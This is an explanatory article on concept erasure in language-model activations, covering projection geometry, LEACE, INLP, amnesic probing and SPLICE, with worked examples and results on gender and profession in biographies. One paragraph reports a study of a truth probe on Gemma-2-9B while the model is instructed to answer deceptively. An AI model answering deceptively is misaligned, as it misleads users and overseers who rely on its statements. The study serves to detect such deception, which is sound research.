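# Concept separability in neural network activations: when removing a subspace damages only one concept and when it cannot

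## What it means to remove one concept from a network's activations

Concept erasure deletes one kind of information from inside a neural network while the network goes on working. A network turns each input into long lists of numbers, one layer after another, and many familiar properties, such as the gender of a person in a text or the tense of a verb, occupy a small part of those lists. Once researchers have located that part, they can set it to zero with simple algebra. They do this, for instance, to keep a classifier from relying on gender or to test whether a language model needs grammar to predict a word. Both uses depend on the deletion being selective. If removing gender also removes profession, a classifier of professions no longer works, and if removing grammar also damages many other things, a drop in the model's accuracy doesn't show that the model needs grammar.

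### Concepts as directions

An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input, or for one token (a word or piece of a word) in that input. The standard version of BERT, a 2018 language model studied in much of the early work, has 768 numbers per token at each layer. Larger language models commonly have 4,096 or more. Just as two numbers fix a point on graph paper, 768 numbers fix a point in a space of 768 dimensions. The activation can be pictured as an arrow from the origin to that point.

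A direction is an arrow of length 1. We measure how far an activation extends along a direction by multiplying their corresponding entries and adding up the products. When both have length 1, this sum is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. A subspace consists of all sums of multiples of a few chosen directions, so one direction gives a line through the origin, and two that don't lie on the same line give a plane.

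In concept erasure, a concept is a property with a list of possible values, and a concept subspace is a set of directions that is supposed to encode it (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026, *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*). *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a concept with n values a subspace of n − 1 dimensions, so a concept with two values needs only one direction.

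The idea that concepts have directions is not obvious, and it owes much to a 2013 observation about word vectors. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes it: subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gives roughly the same vector as subtracting "woman" from "man", as if one direction represented gender for both pairs. The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a direction, is false. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. There is plenty of evidence for the weak form, that some features are directions, but Lee and colleagues object that a claim about "some" features can't be refuted. They want each claim to specify a single model, layer, feature and dataset.

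Researchers usually find a direction with a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. The list of weights is a direction. A probe may succeed by memorising which word goes with which label, so researchers check how well the same probe learns random labels, a control that *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes. A probe may also fail because the experimenter picked the wrong labels. The survey by Lee and colleagues describes an example from OthelloGPT, a small network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, but accuracy rose to 99 percent when researchers relabelled the stones as "mine" and "yours".

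### Deleting a direction

An orthogonal projection removes a direction from each activation by subtracting the activation's component along that direction. Everything orthogonal to the direction stays the same. A two-dimensional example is enough to show how this affects a neighbouring concept.

Suppose concept B has the direction (1, 0) and concept A has the direction (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, and their cosine is 0.6. An input with 5 units of A and 2 units of B has the activation 5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 2 × (1, 0) = (5, 4). Deleting B's direction sets the first coordinate to zero and leaves (0, 4). This removes all of B's contribution and part of A's, which shrinks from (3, 4), with length 5, to (0, 4), with length 4. A keeps 16/25, or 64 percent, of its squared length.

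The same calculation works for any cosine r. Removing B's direction b turns A's direction a into a − rb, which has squared length 1 − 2r² + r², or 1 − r². A therefore loses a fraction r² of its squared length, which is very small when the overlap is slight. At r = 0.1, A keeps 99 percent of its squared length. At 0.7 it keeps 51 percent, and at 1, where A and B are the same direction, it keeps nothing.

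The quantity 1 − r² measures signal strength, which is different from probe accuracy. In the example, a new probe could multiply the surviving 4 units by 1.25 and recover A's original 5 exactly. Without noise, A stays perfectly readable at any cosine short of 1. But real activations contain other material that does not shrink in proportion to A, so a weaker A is harder to distinguish from it. The network's later layers also do not adjust to the removal as a new probe can, because their weights stay fixed. A layer that reads along A's original direction now registers 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 units of A instead of 5, which is the same 64 percent given by 1 − r².

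An oblique projection avoids that loss. It deletes the same direction but leaves a chosen complement unchanged, and the complement need not be at right angles to the deleted direction. Here, mapping (x, y) to (0.75y, y) sends B's direction to zero and leaves A's unchanged, so (5, 4) becomes (3, 4), with all 5 units of A intact. However, the projection distorts other vectors. A unit of noise at (0, 1) becomes (0.75, 1), which is 1.25 times as long. The stretch is 1 divided by the square root of 1 − r², where r is the cosine between A's and B's directions. It reaches about 7 at a cosine of 0.99, and at 1 no such projection exists. The choice between the two projections makes no difference in principle to a freshly trained probe, because either result can be calculated from the other, but it does matter to the layers downstream. LEACE, an erasure method used in the experiments below, is in general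 an oblique projection.

If the directions were random, their cosines would usually be tiny. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), a paper on search systems, shows that the cosine of two random directions in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. That is 0.036 for 768 dimensions and about 0.016 for 4,096. Deleting one random direction from 4,096 dimensions therefore removes about 1/4,096 of another random direction's squared length. The *Lecture Notes on Randomized Linear Algebra* (2016) explain that a random k-dimensional subspace contains about k/d of a fixed vector's squared length, so deleting k directions removes that share.

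BERT can lose many random directions from its final activations before its word predictions get much worse. As a control for their main study in *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted random directions and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Its normal accuracy was 94 percent. Accuracy was 93.8 percent after they deleted 36 directions, about 5 percent of the space, and 89.7 percent after they deleted 264, a third of the space. It fell to 56.5 percent with 585 directions gone and to 12.3 percent with 738 gone.

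Trained networks do not place their concepts at random, so these figures are a baseline rather than a forecast. They still affect how to interpret a low cosine, because a cosine near zero is expected by chance in a large space. Some earlier work took right angles between concept directions as a sign that the network treats the concepts as separate. Lee and colleagues note that later authors weakened this claim by pointing out that random concepts are also nearly at right angles.

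### Four measures

The 1 − r² rule applies to known directions. In practice, researchers estimate a concept's subspace from labelled examples, and different methods give different subspaces. Naowarat and colleagues therefore test the estimate itself, using four measures based on linear probes. In the table, A is the concept to delete and B is the one to preserve. "Full reading" is a probe's score on the untouched activations, and "constant guess" is the score from always naming the most common label.

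| Measure | What the probe does | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | accuracy for A inside A's subspace | full reading of A | constant guess |
| Leakage | accuracy for A after deletion of A's subspace | constant guess | full reading of A |
| Purity | error for B inside A's subspace | constant guess | full reading of B |
| Interference | error for B after deletion of A's subspace | full reading of B | constant guess |

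A is linearly guarded when leakage is as low as it can be for every linear probe. A non-linear classifier may still be able to predict A from the activations.

A claim that concept A is separable from concept B needs all four measures, because a useless subspace can do well on some of them. If A's subspace is the whole activation space, retention and leakage are perfect, but removing it destroys B. Removing a random line damages neither B nor A.

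Retention on its own is especially misleading. One method that Naowarat and colleagues tried on BERT found a gender subspace from which a probe predicted gender with 99.3 percent accuracy, compared with 53.5 percent for a constant guess. After they deleted that subspace, a new probe still predicted gender with 98.7 percent accuracy. The activations encoded gender redundantly, and the method had found one copy. Measuring only retention would have made that subspace look like the one place where BERT encodes gender.

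A subspace can also have poor purity but cause no interference when deleted. This can happen when the network stores B redundantly, so that B is readable inside A's subspace and just as readable after the deletion. Conversely, deleting a subspace with perfect purity can cause interference. Suppose the first number of an activation is n, which varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 10, and the second is n + b, where b is +1 or −1 and encodes B. Concept A is the sign of n. The first number determines A and carries no information about B, so as a subspace for A it has perfect purity. But a probe reads B by subtracting the first number from the second, so after the first number is deleted, a linear probe can identify B with at most about 54 percent accuracy.

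Low leakage means little if a probe could hardly read A before the deletion. Binary concepts are easier to read than concepts with dozens of labels, so raw scores from different tasks are not comparable. The measures are also asymmetric. Deleting B may badly damage A even if deleting A spares B, most often when B has many labels and therefore a large subspace. A deletion that is flawless on the examples used to estimate the subspace can leak on new ones, so Naowarat and colleagues estimate the subspace on one set of examples, train the probes on another and score them on a third.

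### What "entangled" can mean

When deleting one concept also harms another, people tend to call the two entangled. The term covers at least three situations, which need different remedies.

In the two-dimensional example the directions overlapped. That is a fact about geometry, and a better choice of projection can sometimes deal with it.

Concept labels can also be correlated in the data even when the concepts' directions are orthogonal. Guerner and colleagues give a toy case with two verbs, in which "go" occurs only in the singular and "walk" only in the plural. Grammatical number lies on the vertical axis and the verb's identity on the horizontal axis. If the vertical axis is deleted, a probe can still tell singular from plural perfectly, because the verb determines the number. To reduce the probe to a constant guess, a projection must also delete the horizontal axis, which removes the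 verb's identity. The leakage occurs because number and verb never vary independently in the sample, not because the subspace is wrong.

They correct for this by scoring the deletion as if the concept part and the rest of the activation varied independently, pairing the concept part of one activation with the remaining part of another. They also measure the information from the language model's own word probabilities, without a separate probe. When they used LEACE to delete grammatical number from GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model, the deletion removed 69 percent of the information about number by the ordinary measure and 78 percent by the corrected one. In Meta's Llama 2, the figures were 75 and 76 percent. Correlation therefore explained some of the apparent leakage in GPT-2 Large and almost none in Llama 2. Even by the corrected measure, about a quarter of the information remained in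 both models.

Finally, two concepts can share effects on the model's output. English verbs show number in the present tense ("walks", "walk"), but "walked" is both singular and plural. Pushing a model from present to past tense therefore removes number from the verb it produces, although the activation may still carry number in full. The four measures can't detect this because they use only activations. A test for it changes the activation and measures the effect on the output. Lee and colleagues describe one such test, from earlier work by Park and colleagues, in which adding a concept's direction should change that concept in the output but not other concepts that can vary independently of it. When two concepts interact only in the output, a better projection won't help, because the activation never mixed them.

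### Reading a concept and using it

A probe is a separate classifier trained after the network. Its success shows that the information is present in the activations, but the network's later layers may not use it. If those layers' weights along some direction are all zero, a probe can still decode information from that direction, even though the direction has no effect on the model's output. Yonatan Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) treats this disconnect between probe and model as a main limitation of the method.

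Amnesic probing, the method of Elazar and colleagues, is meant to test whether a network uses a property by deleting it from the activations. They trained a probe for the property, deleted the directions it used, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe beat a constant guess. Then they had BERT predict words from the remaining activations. A probe could tell with 85 percent accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59 percent for a constant guess, but deleting that information did not make word prediction less accurate (94.0 percent before, 94.2 after). Deleting information about fine-grained parts of speech cut word prediction accuracy from 94.1 percent to 12.3. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deletion, though six data points are very few for a correlation.

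*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that amnesic probing assumes an eraser that removes only the target property, but whether such an eraser exists is what we want to find out. The original part-of-speech experiment removed 585 of BERT's 768 dimensions. When Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated it in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, they had to remove 765 directions, and removing 765 random directions did even more harm than removing the chosen ones. That result gave no evidence that BERT used parts of speech.

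They then tried two erasers that delete only one direction per label, 45 in all. The first was LEACE. The second, mean projection, finds each direction by subtracting the average activation for all the other labels from the average for that label. Word prediction accuracy fell to 71.0 percent with LEACE and 65.4 percent with mean projection, but stayed at about 94 percent when they deleted 45 random directions. It returned to about 97 percent when they gave the network the correct labels again and retrained the layers after the deletion. BERT therefore does seem to use parts of speech, but deleting them lowers accuracy by about 23 to 29 points, compared with the 82 points suggested by the original experiment.

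Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not repeat the phrase-boundary test because they lacked the data. I think it is the less fragile of the two results, because an imprecise erasure method does too much damage, and this test found none. The result doesn't show whether or where BERT uses the information. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries at an earlier layer and still carries them at the last layer without using them there.

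Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that reads whether a statement is true from the activations of Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, when the model is instructed to answer deceptively. They split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation using a few features from a large set. They ranked the features by how closely they align with the probe's direction, and again by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responds to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Deleting features that ranked high in both flipped up to 27 percent of the model's answers, compared with 6 percent for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1 percent for random features.

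The gap was narrower on statements not used in the ranking, at 12 percent for the shared features and 8.5 percent for the probe's own, with random features still at 1 percent. Alignment with a probe is therefore only a weak indication of what the model uses. The effective deletions also did not make the model honest. In a run of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False", regardless of which answer was correct, and accuracy did not improve.

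## Gender and profession in written biographies

Much of the evidence on selective erasure comes from one collection of short biographies, *Bias in Bios*, which De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built to study gender bias in software that sorts people by occupation. They searched an archive of web pages for lines that began with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, and kept the 397,340 biographies that covered the 28 most common occupations. They cut the first sentence of each biography, which names the job, so that a classifier has to infer the profession from the rest. They took the gender label from pronouns, which makes it binary, a simplification they acknowledge.

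Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, report that 53.7 percent of the biographies describe men and 30 percent describe professors, so always guessing the most common label is right about 54 percent of the time for gender and 30 percent for profession. The two labels are correlated, since most nurses in the collection are women and most surgeons are men. According to the thesis *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024), occupation alone predicts gender with 62 percent accuracy.

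Deleting gendered words from biographies does not eliminate gender bias in predicting occupations. For each occupation, De-Arteaga and colleagues compared how often a neural network correctly identified it for women and for men. The higher the share of women in an occupation, the more the gap tended to favour women, with a correlation of 0.82. Removing first names and pronouns lowered the correlation only to 0.74. Later researchers tried to remove gender from the activations instead. They ran each biography through BERT and kept only the last layer's vector of 768 numbers at the opening [CLS] token.

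### From hundreds of directions to one

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the repeated train-and-delete procedure behind amnesic probing, in *Null It Out*. On BERT representations of the biographies, they trained 300 gender classifiers in turn and deleted one direction after each. Profession accuracy fell from 80.9 to 75.2 percent. They concluded that gender spans dozens to hundreds of directions.

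Two papers from 2022 cast doubt on that conclusion. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues deleted only the difference-in-means direction from a set of word vectors. This hid gender from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, with less change to which words lie near each other. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues trained a classifier to predict gender while training a projection to raise the classifier's error. Their method, R-LACE, cut gender accuracy on the biographies from 99.3 to 52.5 percent by removing only one direction, while profession accuracy fell only from 79.1 to 78.9 percent.

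One INLP direction, by contrast, left gender accuracy at 99.0 percent. A hundred INLP directions did bring it down to 53.2, but profession accuracy dropped to 71.9. (The experimenters had first compressed the activations to 300 dimensions, so this was a third of the space.)

A classifier's weights are a poor choice of direction to delete because they describe how to read a concept, which can differ from how the network encodes it. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this in its appendix with a data set of four points. The first coordinate is +1 or −1 at random, the label is independently +1 or −1, and the second coordinate is their sum. The points are (1, 2) and (−1, 0) for the label +1, and (1, 0) and (−1, −2) for the label −1.

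The best linear classifier has weights (−1, 1), so it subtracts the first coordinate from the second, which recovers the label exactly. The first coordinate carries no information about the label, and the classifier uses it only to cancel the irrelevant part of the second.

INLP first deletes the direction (−1, 1), which projects the four points onto the diagonal, where their coordinates add up to 3, 1, −1 and −3, with labels +1, −1, +1 and −1. A new classifier with one threshold still gets three of the four right. The next round deletes the diagonal too, which leaves nothing, so the first coordinate is lost even though it had no connection with the label. Deleting (0, 1) instead, the direction along which the averages for the two labels differ, hides the label in one step and keeps the first coordinate.

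### How LEACE works

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, starts from those differences between averages. It has a formula, so there is no training loop. The steps are:

1. **Covariance.** For every coordinate of the activation and every label, compute the covariance between the coordinate and an indicator that is 1 for that label and 0 otherwise. The resulting column for a label is the average activation for that label minus the overall average, multiplied by the label's frequency. The two gender columns point in opposite directions and span a line. The 28 profession columns span at most 27 dimensions.
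2. **Whitening.** Transform the activations so that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions are correlated. The matrix that does this, W, is the inverse square root of the activations' covariance matrix.
3. **Projection.** In the whitened space, delete the covariance columns by orthogonal projection.
4. **Unwhitening.** Undo the transformation with the inverse of W, which restores the original scales and correlations.

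LEACE replaces an activation x with x − W⁻¹PW(x − μ), where μ is the average activation and P is the orthogonal projection onto the whitened covariance columns. The projection is orthogonal in the whitened space but usually oblique in the original one.

On the four points, LEACE computes the second coordinate minus the first and subtracts the result from the second coordinate. It uses the classifier's weights, (−1, 1), to calculate how much to remove, and removes that amount along the difference in averages, (0, 1).

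| Activation | Label | After orthogonal deletion | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | +1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | +1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Both deletions make the labels indistinguishable. The orthogonal projection moves two points by a distance of 2 and leaves the other two in place, for an average squared change of 2. LEACE moves every point by 1, for an average squared change of 1. LEACE does less damage because the first coordinate partly predicts the second, and it replaces the second coordinate with that prediction, while the orthogonal projection sets it to zero.

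LEACE's smaller change helps layers with fixed weights, but not a newly trained probe. Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech from the input to every layer of Meta's LLaMA 7B and measured the model's error in predicting text. It rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an orthogonal eraser built from the same kind of covariance. Predicting from word frequencies alone gives an error of 2.90, so the model did worse than that with the orthogonal eraser. Erasing random subspaces of the same size had no measurable effect.

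The oblique projection has its own drawback, the stretching described in the previous section. At certain layers of some models, the stretching made the activations grow until the computation failed. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by blending in some of the orthogonal projection wherever LEACE increased the total variance.

### What the guarantee covers

After LEACE, all labels have the same average activation in the data used to fit it. Belrose and colleagues prove that this condition is equivalent to linear guardedness, which means that no linear probe has a lower expected loss than a constant guess. A linear probe's average score for a label is its score on that label's average activation, so equal average activations give equal average scores. Probes are trained to minimise a convex loss, and variation around an average score can never reduce the expected value of such a loss. LEACE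 is the linear map with a constant shift that achieves guardedness with the smallest average squared change to the activations.

The theorem is about loss, and accuracy can behave differently. Suppose two labels are equally common and one coordinate is always 0 for label B. For label A, it is −1 in 90 percent of cases and 9 in the other 10 percent. The coordinate averages 0 for both labels, so LEACE deletes nothing, and standard training produces a classifier that makes the same prediction for every case. Yet a threshold at −0.5 classifies 95 percent of cases correctly.

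The guarantee does not cover non-linear probes. After R-LACE was applied to a set of word vectors, linear probes could no longer predict gender from them, but a small neural network still did so with over 90 percent accuracy.

*Null It Out* points out that gender can be unreadable across a whole set of biographies and still be readable within one profession, such as nursing. This may help explain a result in the LEACE paper. When Belrose and colleagues applied their profession classifier to the erased activations, its accuracy fell from 79.3 to 77.3 percent, and the typical gap in recognition between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained it on those activations, accuracy rose to 78.1 percent, but the gap rose again to 0.158.

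Saillenfest (2026), in *MUtE*, calls LEACE the state of the art for linear erasure and treats non-linear erasure as an open problem. After his own non-linear eraser is applied to the biographies, even a small neural network predicts gender no better than a constant guess. Profession accuracy falls from 80.0 to 70.2 percent, compared with 55.4 and 51.2 percent under two earlier non-linear methods. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, do better, keeping profession accuracy at about 74 percent with gender accuracy at about 56 percent.

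Some of that loss is unavoidable. If a classifier could still identify every profession perfectly, it could guess gender from the profession with 62 percent accuracy, so no eraser can hide gender from every possible classifier and leave profession intact. Simai and colleagues state more generally that perfect preservation and perfect erasure are incompatible when the content to be kept depends on the concept to be erased. LEACE can preserve more of the profession information because it only has to hide gender from linear probes, and choosing the most likely of 28 professions and then guessing a gender from it is not a linear operation.

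### The same activations, different subspaces

The studies above measured what was left after a deletion. Naowarat and colleagues also examined the deleted subspace itself, and compared LEACE with several other ways of estimating one. They used the weights of two linear classifiers, logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis, the second of which also accounts for the spread of activations within each label. They also used the covariance columns without whitening, which for gender amounts to the difference-in-means direction, and random subspaces as a control. The figures below are percentages. Retention and leakage are accuracies for the deleted concept, and purity and interference are error rates for the other concept.

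| Subspace | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gender**: best possible | 99.1 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Random | 60.3 | 99.1 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
| Discriminant analysis | 99.3 | 99.0 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Covariance | 99.1 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| **Profession**: best possible | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 |
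| Random | 53.4 | 74.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Logistic regression | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| Discriminant analysis | 76.0 | 63.0 | 26.6 | 0.8 |
| Covariance | 72.0 | 30.0 | 0.8 | 15.2 |
| LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |

Every subspace except the random one gives near-maximum retention for gender, but leakage differs sharply between methods. Logistic regression, as the previous section showed, found only one copy of gender. Deleting the classifier-based subspaces interferes little with profession because it removes almost nothing, so the low interference is not evidence of selectivity. LEACE does remove gender, lowering gender accuracy to 58.6 percent, and it raises the error on profession by only 1.2 points.

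The 58.6 percent is still five percentage points above the accuracy of a constant guess. Earlier work trained its probes on the same data used to fit the eraser, where LEACE's leakage is zero by construction, but this test used new data. When Naowarat and colleagues repeated the test on BERT models further trained to predict professions, gender leakage after LEACE rose to 68.5 percent. With speech recordings, LEACE leaks far more for unfamiliar speakers.

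LEACE matches discriminant analysis on retention and purity, and matches the covariance method almost exactly on leakage and interference. This follows from the algebra of the four points. LEACE measures a concept with a classifier's weights, so a probe inside its subspace gets the same information as the classifier. It deletes along the differences in averages, so what remains holds the same information as what the covariance method leaves.

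### Why removing profession harms gender

When LEACE erases profession instead of gender, it is no longer selective. Profession accuracy falls to 30.0 percent, exactly the accuracy of a constant guess, but the error on gender rises from 0.9 to 15.1 percent. Measuring only the effect of erasing gender would have made the two concepts look separable.

Naowarat and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the number of dimensions removed. Gender has two labels, so LEACE deletes a single direction from the 768-dimensional space, and that direction is unlikely to contain much that a profession probe uses. Perfect purity is also easy to achieve for the gender subspaces, because one number per biography can hardly distinguish 28 professions. Deleting profession removes up to 27 dimensions, which leaves far more room for overlap with gender.

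The number of dimensions can't be the whole explanation, though, because deleting a random subspace the same size as the profession one left the error on gender at 0.9 percent. The choice of directions also matters. The directions that separate the professions' averages contain a lot of gender information, and a probe restricted to the covariance subspace for profession predicts gender with 99.2 percent accuracy.

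Correlated labels are one likely reason. Suppose that gender adds +1 along some direction for a woman and −1 for a man, and that 90 percent of nurses are women. The average for nurses is then +0.8 along that direction, even if BERT encodes nursing and gender at right angles. An eraser that works from averages therefore treats that 0.8 as part of the representation of nursing. The same happens to some degree in every profession with an uneven mix of women and men.

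Naowarat and colleagues used the biographies in their natural proportions, so their result doesn't show how much of the 14-point rise comes from the labels and how much from overlap inside BERT. Repeating the test on a sample with equal numbers of men and women in every profession would help separate the two. LEACE cannot protect gender because it doesn't use the gender labels. SPLICE, a later eraser, also uses the labels of a second concept.

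### Why there may be no single gender subspace

BERT spreads information about gender widely across its activations. A probe predicts gender with 95.4 percent accuracy from a random subspace the size of the profession subspace, which is less than 4 percent of the full space. Training BERT on professions spreads information about profession just as widely. In models trained this way, a random subspace of that size gives 84.1 percent profession accuracy, the same as all 768 dimensions, and deleting it does not lower accuracy.

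Many different subspaces have high retention for the same concept. Researchers have often estimated a concept's subspace from a probe's weights and then drawn conclusions from its shape or its angle to other subspaces. Naowarat and colleagues object that another subspace with equally high retention might have a different shape and different angles, so they also want evidence of low leakage.

INLP can find hundreds of directions that predict gender, yet deleting a single well-chosen direction is nearly enough to hide gender from linear probes. To see how both can be true, suppose two coordinates each equal the label, +1 or −1, plus a little independent noise. A probe can read the label from either coordinate or from their sum. Deleting the first coordinate leaves the copy in the second. But the averages for the two labels differ along (1, 1), and deleting that direction leaves only the difference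 between the coordinates, in which the label cancels and noise remains. With a hundred copies, deleting the one direction along which the averages differ would still remove the label.

Belrose and colleagues prove that any linear eraser must delete the differences between the label averages, so linear erasure has a unique minimum. But those averages depend on the sample of biographies as well as the network, and they change if the mix of professions among men and women changes. The differences are also not always the best predictor of the concept. In the BERT models trained on professions, a probe predicts gender with 72.9 percent accuracy from the difference-in-means line and 95.9 percent accuracy from the line that discriminant analysis finds.

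## Protecting one concept while removing a correlated one

Correlated labels, such as gender and nursing in the biographies, can spoil an erasure even if the network stores the two concepts in orthogonal directions. Measuring the network's geometry more accurately does not help, because the problem comes from the correlation in the sample.

### When one label determines the other

Guerner and colleagues' two-verb example is the extreme case. In their toy language, 70 percent of the verbs are "goes" and 30 percent are "walk", while "go" and "walks" never occur. Before we look at an activation, our uncertainty about grammatical number is 0.88 bits (−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3).

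Deleting the number axis is the correct deletion, but it leaves this measure at 0.88 bits because the number can still be inferred from the verb. Only a projection that sends every activation to the origin reduces the measure to zero.

A larger sample from the same language would not help, because it would still lack "go" and "walks". Guerner and colleagues' correction supplies these forms by pairing parts of different activations. The verb part of "goes" is combined with the number part of "walk" in 21 percent of the pairs (0.7 × 0.3), and the result represents the missing "go". In the recombined set, each verb is singular 70 percent of the time, so knowing the verb no longer helps predict number, and deleting the number axis now counts as a complete erasure.

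The correction can be large in real models. LEACE was tested on GPT-2 Large and Llama 2, using opinions about food, service, noise and ambiance in restaurant reviews. In one case it seemed to remove only 27 percent of the information about the concept, but the corrected figure was 74 percent. Presumably the rest of a review often reveals what the reviewer thought of any one aspect.

Guerner and colleagues used recombination only to score erasers. The calculation is too large to use for finding a better subspace, so they still fitted LEACE to the correlated data. Excluding information about the concept itself, the single direction that LEACE deleted held 23 percent as much information about the next word as the full activation did, averaged over their concepts and models. They take this as a sign that concept features correlate strongly with other features.

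### Probes that borrow from the other concept

Perfect correlation between concepts is rare, but a probe trained to detect one concept can also use the features of another that is only weakly correlated with it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that, under fairly mild conditions, this happens even when the concept's own features are enough to predict it perfectly.

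A gender probe can also use profession because training maximizes the margin, the distance from the boundary between the two labels to the nearest examples. Take four people whose first coordinate encodes profession and whose second encodes gender: a male surgeon at (1, 1), a female nurse at (−1, −1), a female surgeon at (1, −3) and a male nurse at (−1, 3). The sign of the second coordinate gives everyone's gender, with a margin of 1. But a probe that adds the two coordinates also classifies everyone correctly, and its margin is 1.41. Training therefore favors the sum, which gives profession as much weight as gender.

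The proof requires only that the correlated feature correctly classifies the hardest examples, those nearest the boundary. In this example, those are the male surgeon and the female nurse. The other two people break the stereotype, but their gender is so easy to classify that the probe still uses profession.

INLP, the repeated train-and-delete method, removes the direction (1, 1), which moves both the male surgeon and the female nurse to (0, 0). Before the deletion, a profession classifier that reads only the first coordinate was right about all four people without using gender. Now it can't separate these two. The deletion has also made its output depend on gender, so it classifies another male surgeon, who moves from (1, 2) to (−0.5, 0.5), as a nurse.

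Kumar and colleagues checked this on RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. They used three tasks, each with a correlated concept:

- whether one sentence contradicts another, with the presence of words such as "no" and "nobody" as the concept;
- whether a tweet mentions another user, with the author's gender as the concept;
- whether a tweet is positive or negative, with the author's race as the concept.

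For each task, they trained a classifier on examples that all had the same value of the concept, so the classifier could not learn to rely on it. Then they froze the classifier and ran INLP. Removing only the concept should therefore not have changed the classifier's accuracy. But whenever the task and concept labels were correlated at all, accuracy on contradictions fell to the level of random guessing, and accuracy on both tweet tasks fell below 60 percent.

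Stopping INLP early is not a safe remedy. In another test, the task was to spot number words such as "fifteen", and the concept to be removed was sentence length, which the experimenters could change directly. At one level of correlation, by the time the classifier's accuracy began to drop, changing the length shifted its predicted probability by about 25 percent, which was more than before INLP started.

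Removing the concept lowered accuracy even in classifiers that did not use it. This is a problem for amnesic probing, which treats a drop in accuracy as evidence that a classifier uses the concept. Kumar and colleagues suggest first testing each removal method on a classifier that does not use the concept, and rejecting the method if the classifier relies on the concept afterwards.

Another method, adversarial removal, trains the network against a probe. In tests on the contradiction task, the probe's accuracy stopped falling at a level that varied with the correlation between the task and concept labels. Even a perfect removal would leave the probe this accurate, because it could still guess the concept from the task label. So we can't tell from the remaining accuracy whether the concept's own features are gone.

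### SPLICE: an eraser that is told what to keep

LEACE doesn't train a probe, but correlated labels still affect it through the average activation of each class. Suppose half of a sample are surgeons and half are nurses, 90 percent of the surgeons are men, and 90 percent of the nurses are women. Each activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for surgeons and −1 for nurses, and the second is 1 for men and −1 for women. The average man is at (0.8, 1) and the average woman is at (−0.8, −1), so the line between them runs partly along the profession axis.

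Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, designed an eraser that takes a second set of labels, for the concept to protect. They called it SPLICE, and Holstege and colleagues renamed it SPLINCE for the version published at the NeurIPS conference. It has two constraints:

1. The erased activations have zero covariance with the concept to remove. This is LEACE's condition, and it ensures linear guardedness.
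2. The erased activations have the same covariance with the protected concept as the original ones had.

The covariance in the second constraint is a vector with one entry per coordinate. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) notes that preserving only the vector's size would be a weaker requirement. A layer with fixed weights also depends on the vector's direction, because its weights extract the protected concept along the direction in which training encoded it.

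Many linear maps satisfy both constraints. SPLICE is the one that changes the activations least, by average squared distance, and Holstege and colleagues prove that it is unique. Like LEACE, it whitens the activations, deletes something and undoes the whitening:

x → x − W⁻¹SW(x − μ)

As before, W is the whitening matrix and μ is the average activation. LEACE and SPLICE differ in S, which determines what to subtract. LEACE uses an orthogonal projection, while SPLICE uses an oblique one that subtracts everything in the whitened covariance subspace of the unwanted concept, and nothing from the protected concept's covariance subspace or from directions orthogonal to both.

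For two binary concepts, each of those subspaces is a line. Let u be the unit vector along the unwanted concept's line, v the unit vector along the protected one's, and c their cosine. Then

S = u(u − cv)ᵀ / (1 − c²)

The formula takes the dot product of the whitened activation with the part of u perpendicular to v, divides it by 1 − c², and subtracts that multiple of u from the activation. This leaves an activation along v unchanged, because the dot product is zero, and removes an activation along u entirely. If c is zero, the formula reduces to LEACE.

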